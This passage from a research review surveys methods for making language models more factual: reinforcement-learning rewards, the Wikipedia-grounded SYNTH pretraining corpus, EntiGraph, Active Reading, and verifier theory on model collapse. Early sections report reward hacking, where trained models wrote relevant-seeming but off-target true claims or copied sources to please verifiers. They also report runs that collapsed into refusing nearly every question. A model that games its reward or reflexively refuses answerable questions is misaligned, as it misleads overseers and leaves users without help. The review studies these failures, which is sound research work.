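In biographies, the binary reward cut the number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6 but reduced correct claims only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, the model declined to answer 55% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, and correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told the model to guess anyway, its accuracy was as high as before training, so it had not lost the facts.

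The side effects were small partly because the researchers stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. The VeriScore run's Alpaca Eval score still fell by 23%, so the rule either did not cover that run or took effect too late. Their VeriScore reward also seems to have lacked the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found necessary.

The model also exploited each of the other rewards tried. When the reward was the share of claims that no document contradicted, the model wrote correct but less relevant statements. When the reward was a factuality rating from 0 to 10, it learned the styles that the verifier rated highly. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models answering from supplied documents similarly exploit rewards for faithfulness by copying their sources, and that common defences only shift the problem.

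### Rewards that push a model into silence

A model can also exploit the reward by refusing to answer. *KnowRL* (2025) gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, and also scores format and the facts in the model's reasoning. If the model is right with probability $p$, an attempt scores $3p-1$ on average, so refusing scores higher whenever $p$ is below two thirds. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the training, four runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of the time. A run with preliminary fine-tuning and a lower learning rate avoided this.

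They also tested the released KnowRL model. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its score on the measure KnowRL reports rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but that measure excludes refusals. Correct answers fell from 9 to 2, and the model refused 93% of the questions.

*KARL* traces such collapses to the way GRPO compares answers within a group. For example, a correct answer might score 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. On a hard question, a group will often contain only wrong answers and refusals. Each refusal then scores above the group's average, so training makes refusing more likely. If this happens often enough early in training, the model refuses everything, all rewards become equal, and it stops learning.

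KARL makes the reward depend on what the model can currently answer. If at least one answer in a question's group is correct, correct answers earn 1 and both errors and refusals earn −1. If no answer is correct, refusals earn 1 and errors earn −1. In a first stage, only correct answers earn a reward on half the questions, which gives the model time to improve before it learns to refuse. The table compares methods on Natural Questions, all starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and using questions from the same training set.

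| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% |
| RL, reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| RL, fixed reward for refusing | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL made about as many errors as R-Tuning, whose refusal labels stay fixed, and its share of correct answers was 18 points higher. Compared with a reward for correct answers only, KARL produced 13.6 points fewer correct answers but also 27 points fewer wrong ones.

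That reward also brought out many facts that ordinary fine-tuning did not. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on Natural Questions was 30.2% at first, 29.5% after fine-tuning and 46.4% after reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 5.4% to 4.7%, perhaps because the model had learned few of those facts.

### Rewarding what the base model knows

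KARL needs a correct short answer to each training question, so it does not suit biographies. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a reward for long answers from the base model's knowledge. They had the base model write eight answers to each prompt and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They removed duplicates and trivia from the supported claims to make a checklist of true facts that the base model can produce. They also used the supported and refuted claims to train a small model to judge whether a claim is true without consulting documents.

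During reinforcement learning, the factual part of the reward has three components. Recall is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly. Precision is the share of the checklist items addressed in the answer that are correct. Truthfulness is the small model's average score for all the claims in the answer. The best version gave truthfulness half the weight and the other two a quarter each.

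Suppose the checklist for Meitner has four facts. An answer that states only that she was a physicist might score 0.99 for truthfulness, and one that states all four facts might score 0.90. Ranking by truthfulness alone would put the shorter answer first. With the checklist included, the shorter answer scores 0.81 and the full answer scores 0.95.

The experiments on Qwen2.5 14B showed the same conflict. LongWiki, a test of long answers based on Wikipedia, measures recall as the number of supported claims in an answer relative to a target of 32.

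| Reward | FActScore, biographies | Factuality, LongWiki | Recall, LongWiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| Both | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% |

The combined reward improved factuality without making the answers less complete. Each training step took 127 seconds, compared with 1,056 for a reward based on FActScore. But a lucky guess in one of the eight answers can enter the checklist, and the reward then trains the model to state a fact it has barely learned.

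### Independent tests

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five published methods, including KnowRL and the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. None clearly improved on the starting model overall. With the Chen and Kulikov reward, factuality on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with 25.9% to 47.1% in the original paper. But the rerun used about a tenth of the published training steps and updated only a small set of added weights, so it is weak evidence against the full method. The study did not test the binary reward or the checklist.

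Another of the five, FAITH, shows that factuality alone can be misleading. Its biographies had the highest share of supported claims, but their average length had dropped from 274 words to 3. FAITH's fine-tuning data consist of short quiz answers, and the later reinforcement learning did not make the model's output long again.

With each of the other four methods, between 36% and 46% of the biographies were padded with true claims that did not address the request. The model trained with the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues was at the low end of this range, so although that reward does not penalize padding, it did not evidently increase it in this short run.

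The checker's errors can also push a model in the wrong direction. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. A reward based on VeriScore will therefore penalize many true claims, probably those whose evidence is hard to find. *FARCA* (2026) tries to reduce this noise by giving less weight to verdicts that seem less reliable, based on how much each verdict depends on key sentences in the evidence.

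### Filtered data followed by a reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues combined the two approaches. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on the most factual of its ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts. This raised factuality by 10.9 points but cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. Reinforcement learning then added another 12.2 points and raised the number of supported claims above its original level. They did not report results for reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the filtered data contributed to the final model.

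Their filter also selects whole answers by how much of the text is true, so a lucky guess makes an answer more likely to be selected. A stricter method would first remove the claims that the base model does not know, as Recall Rewrite does, and then apply a factuality reward. Becker and colleagues stopped after fine-tuning, and none of these reinforcement learning studies tried combining the two steps. A proper test would need four models, one for each combination of filtered or unfiltered training data, with or without the reward.

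## SYNTH: grounding machine-written pretraining text in source passages

Methods that filter claims or rank answers start with a model that already has some knowledge. A model at the start of pretraining has random weights and no knowledge to check text against. If other models write its training text, any check has to rely on an outside source or on the model that wrote the text.

*It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the company Pleias and several universities, introduces SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens of generated text. The researchers pretrained a family of small models on SYNTH alone, without separate fine-tuning or preference training. They based the factual items on Wikipedia passages to control which facts the models learn.

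### From a passage to a training item

The passages come from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, mostly from a list of important topics that Wikipedia's editors maintain. SYNTH uses each passage 100 times, in three steps.

1. A query model reads the passage and writes a question, following randomly chosen settings such as the difficulty and the kind of user.
2. A search program finds the most similar passage elsewhere in the collection.
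3. A reasoning model reads the question and both passages, then writes a chain of reasoning and an answer.

The researchers had trained the query and reasoning models on examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model.

Having the passage in the prompt makes errors less likely but does not rule them out. If the passage is about Lise Meitner and the search program adds one about Otto Hahn, the reasoning model could write that Meitner won Hahn's Nobel Prize. *It's All Training* describes no step that compares the finished answer with the passages. Two classifiers rated samples of the text for qualities such as educational value, but not for truth. Arithmetic is an exception, because the pipeline recalculates the solution whenever it changes the numbers in a problem.

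### Where the hedges come from

About 20% of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, for instance because they are absurd or ambiguous. The researchers expected that a model trained only on questions with confident answers would learn to always answer.

The reasoning also contains symbols that mark individual claims as certain or uncertain, which the reasoning model learned to use from Gemini's examples. R-Tuning and UNITref took their uncertainty labels from the model they were about to train, but SYNTH's markers cannot reflect what the trained model can recall, because that model does not exist yet. The markers can help only if the reasoning model, which has access to the passage, tends to mark as uncertain the facts that the trained model will later recall badly.

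### Scores on the source articles

The researchers measured factual precision by asking each model "What do you know about [subject]?" for 500 subjects from the source articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled each claim in the answers as supported by the Wikipedia article, contradicted by it, or inconclusive if the article did neither. Precision is the share of claims that are supported, excluding inconclusive ones. The stricter factuality score also counts inconclusive claims against the model.

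The table compares three SYNTH models with models trained mainly on web text. The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Contradicted | Precision | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 0.35 billion | 200 billion | 17.3% | 65.1% | 32.4% |
| SmolLM2 | 0.36 billion | 4 trillion | 16.0% | 61.8% | 26.6% |
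| SYNTH | 0.6 billion | 158 billion | 11.0% | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 16.3% | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 5 trillion | 8.0% | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| SYNTH | 13 billion (1 billion active) | 50 billion | 10.3% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| OLMoE | 7 billion (1 billion active) | 5.1 trillion | 7.0% | 82.6% | 33.4% |

The SYNTH models had the highest factuality in each size group with a small fraction of the training data. The largest one had slightly lower precision than OLMoE, and the article contradicted more of its claims, but it led on factuality because fewer of its claims were inconclusive. Some inconclusive claims may be true statements that a web-trained model learned elsewhere, so the score favours models whose training data covered the article.

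The SYNTH models had studied these articles intensively. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 600 Wikipedia articles outside the collection.

| Model | Subjects | Declined to answer | Precision when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 13 billion | In the collection | 19.8% | 81.8% |
| SYNTH, 13 billion | Outside it | 66.8% | 61.7% |
| OLMoE | In the collection | 0.8% | 82.7% |
| OLMoE | Outside it | 7.2% | 81.1% |

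The SYNTH model declined to answer about most unfamiliar subjects, as a user would want, but when it did answer, it was much less reliable than OLMoE. Its answers averaged 4.8 supported and 3.0 contradicted claims, compared with 19.0 and 4.4 for OLMoE. The SYNTH model learned fewer facts because it was trained on less text, so this is not a fair test of whether generated text is better or worse than web text. The results do show that basing training text on real passages does not stop a model from making things up about other subjects.

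In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained two more 0.6-billion-parameter models with the same design and number of steps, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. Even after extra instruction training, these models answered 10.2% and 13.5% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with 24.3% for the SYNTH model. This suggests that the data caused the improvement, but SYNTH differs from raw Wikipedia in its question format, repetition and reasoning as well as its source passages. The researchers do not report these two models' scores on the entity descriptions.

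### Whether the hedges track accuracy

The researchers sorted the models' reasoning by whether symbols for certainty or uncertainty were more common. They then compared the average share of supported claims in the answers that followed.

| SYNTH model | Mostly certain | Mostly uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million parameters | 17% | 17% |
| 0.35 billion | 35% | 25% |
| 0.6 billion | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion | 50% | 41% |

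The hedges are somewhat informative in every model except the smallest, but not enough for a reader to rely on them. The article supported only half of the largest model's claims even when that model was mostly certain. The three larger models made about 15% to 20% fewer claims when they were mostly uncertain.

Removing the reasoning, including its markers, from the training data lowered the 0.6-billion-parameter model's score on TruthfulQA from 42.6% to 33.5%. It barely affected average scores on five tests of factual recall. The reasoning may help a model avoid misconceptions without helping it remember facts. But the researchers trained each version only once and did not remove the markers separately from the rest of the reasoning.

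### EntiGraph and Active Reading

Two earlier methods also expand source documents into much larger training sets, but they use them to continue training a pretrained model. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduced EntiGraph. GPT-4 first lists the people, places and concepts in a document. It then writes about how each pair or group of three is related, with the document still in the prompt. This produced 455 million tokens from 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens.

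Training Llama 3 8B on this text raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the books from 39.5% to 56.2%, without access to the books during the test. Training on the books themselves lowered accuracy. GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the books, so the smaller model's higher score did not come only from GPT-4's prior knowledge.

Yang and colleagues also counted false claims in summaries that the models wrote from memory. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the raw books added many false claims and few important true ones. The EntiGraph model added a larger number of important true claims, with only a small increase in false ones. The researchers did not systematically check the generated text. They read a few of the books, checked some of the text about them and found no errors, but warned that GPT-4 might invent relations when writing about harder material such as research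 papers.

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had a model choose its own ways to study a document, such as making a timeline or quizzing itself, and then write the study material. On questions about obscure facts in Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B scored 15.9% after repeated training on the articles, 47.9% after training on generated questions and answers, and 66.3% after Active Reading. The researchers then used the method to generate a trillion tokens from six million Wikipedia articles. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model answered 23.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 7.3% for the original Llama model and 17.1% for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

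These scores count correct answers but do not separate wrong answers from refusals, so they cannot show whether the model hallucinates less. Some errors were plausible mix-ups. When asked who won a certain award in 2010, one partly trained model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year.

The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models each did better when trained on text they had written themselves. The smaller model scored 66.3% with its own text and 62.3% with the larger model's. Lin, Berges and colleagues suggest that a model learns better from text close to what it already understands. FLAME used a similar idea to choose fine-tuning answers.

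### Whether a teacher's errors reach the student

*It's All Training* criticizes both methods because they lack SYNTH's grounding and so allow the teacher's hallucinations to pass to the student. But EntiGraph also includes the source document in the prompt, and SYNTH also lacks a factual check after generation, so the criticism applies to SYNTH too. The paper cites two other papers for the claim but does not test it. One is the Prereq-Tune study, whose main experiments concern unfamiliar facts rather than a teacher's mistakes.

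*ErrOPD* (2026) offers more direct evidence that errors can spread from teacher to student, though the errors it studied were not factual. In one experiment, a teacher model cut lists short in 2.25% of its outputs. Student models then learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on text the students had written. With forward KL, which penalizes a student for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher gives high probability, students made the error in about 1.5% of their outputs. With reverse KL, which penalizes a student for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability, the error did not appear in any of 6,400 outputs. Ordinary training on a teacher's text is closer to forward KL, because it raises the probability of whatever the teacher wrote, including its rare mistakes.

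Student models may also copy a teacher's confidence. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students had answered correctly before learning from a teacher but got wrong afterwards. Some students gave fluent false answers, most often on questions of fact. An unconfirmed explanation is that reinforcement learning had taught the teacher to guess and the students copied the habit.

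### How good a verifier has to be

Training repeatedly on model output can make each new model worse than the last, which researchers call model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied when filtering prevents it. Their theory covers a simple task, sorting items into two classes using labels from another model. A label is wrong with probability $p$. A verifier keeps each correct label with probability $\phi$ and each wrong label with probability $\psi$. With unlimited data, the trained classifier is perfect if

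$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

and learns the exact opposite of the right answer if $p$ is above $p_\star$. The condition is the same as $(1-p)\,\phi > p\,\psi$, which means that more correct labels than wrong ones survive the filter.

Suppose 60 out of 100 labels are wrong.

| Verifier | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | $p_\star$ | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 0.50 | Fails |
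| Keeps 80% of correct, 60% of wrong | 32 | 36 | 0.57 | Fails |
| Keeps 80% of correct, 40% of wrong | 32 | 24 | 0.67 | Succeeds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | Succeeds |

The third verifier leaves a training set with 43% wrong labels, but the classifier still learns the right rule. Every example provides evidence about the same rule, so the correct majority outweighs the errors.

Facts such as burial places share no such rule, so correct statements about other people's graves cannot fix a wrong one about Meitner's. Repetition might help, since SYNTH uses each passage 100 times and correct copies would outnumber a few random mistakes. But if the reasoning model misreads the passage the same way every time, or Wikipedia is wrong, the copies will repeat the error. A language model also learns proportions, so if 10% of the items about Meitner's grave name the wrong village, a well-calibrated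 model will name it about 10% of the time. So a model may still hallucinate even when the verifier is good enough for the theorem.

Feng and colleagues also tested their idea on real models. A small transformer that calculates the eigenvalues of matrices got worse when trained on ten million unchecked answers from an earlier model. Accuracy nearly doubled when a perfect verifier filtered the answers. The trained model still outperformed the earlier one when the verifier kept all the correct answers and up to about half of the wrong ones.

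A weaker model was sometimes the better verifier. When Llama 2 wrote news summaries, selecting those it found most probable gave better training data than using Llama 3 to select them the same way, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries. The measure was word overlap with human summaries, so the result is little evidence about factual accuracy.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved for linear regression that if a biased verifier filters the data over repeated rounds, the model eventually converges to the verifier's best estimate. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11 and the model starts at 14. The model's error falls from 4 to 1 but goes no lower. A model that started at 10.2 would get worse. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the final estimate. The equivalent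 in factual text would be a verifier that marks the Einstein myth as correct, so that every model trained on the data it filters gradually learns the myth.

Later work adds further conditions. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, derive error bounds that depend on how strict the verifier is, how noisy the generated data are and how wrong the original model was. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that models trained on a constant amount of filtered data per round first improved and then declined, and that increasing the amount each round generally worked better. SYNTH uses only one round of generation and starts from Wikipedia, so these long-run dangers matter less for it than for a series of models that learn from one another.

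### The missing comparison

None of the studies of SYNTH, EntiGraph or Active Reading compares a model trained on a generated collection with one trained on the same collection after a factual check. Researchers have made such comparisons for other kinds of data. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) trained a model on its own code, varied only the filter, and attributed the differences in results to the verifier's precision. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) trained command-line agents on a teacher's attempts at tasks. Removing the failed attempts changed the score from 56.0 to 56.4 on one set of tasks and from 53.2 to 55.4 on a harder set, with a margin of two to three points on each score. The filtered sets were also smaller, so filtering at least saved training time.

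A factual version would need three models, one trained on all of SYNTH, one only on items whose claims the source passages support, and one on a random selection the same size as the supported set. Tests would have to cover subjects inside and outside the collection, with refusals counted separately. The cost of checking is probably not the obstacle. SYNTH has about 78 million items, and if each contained ten claims, MiniCheck could check them all for about $14,000 at the price reported for its benchmark.

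The benefit of filtering depends on how many errors the generated text contains, which *It's All Training* does not report. If only one claim in a thousand contradicts its passage, filtering is unlikely to make a measurable difference. Checking a random sample of a few thousand items would be an easy first step.
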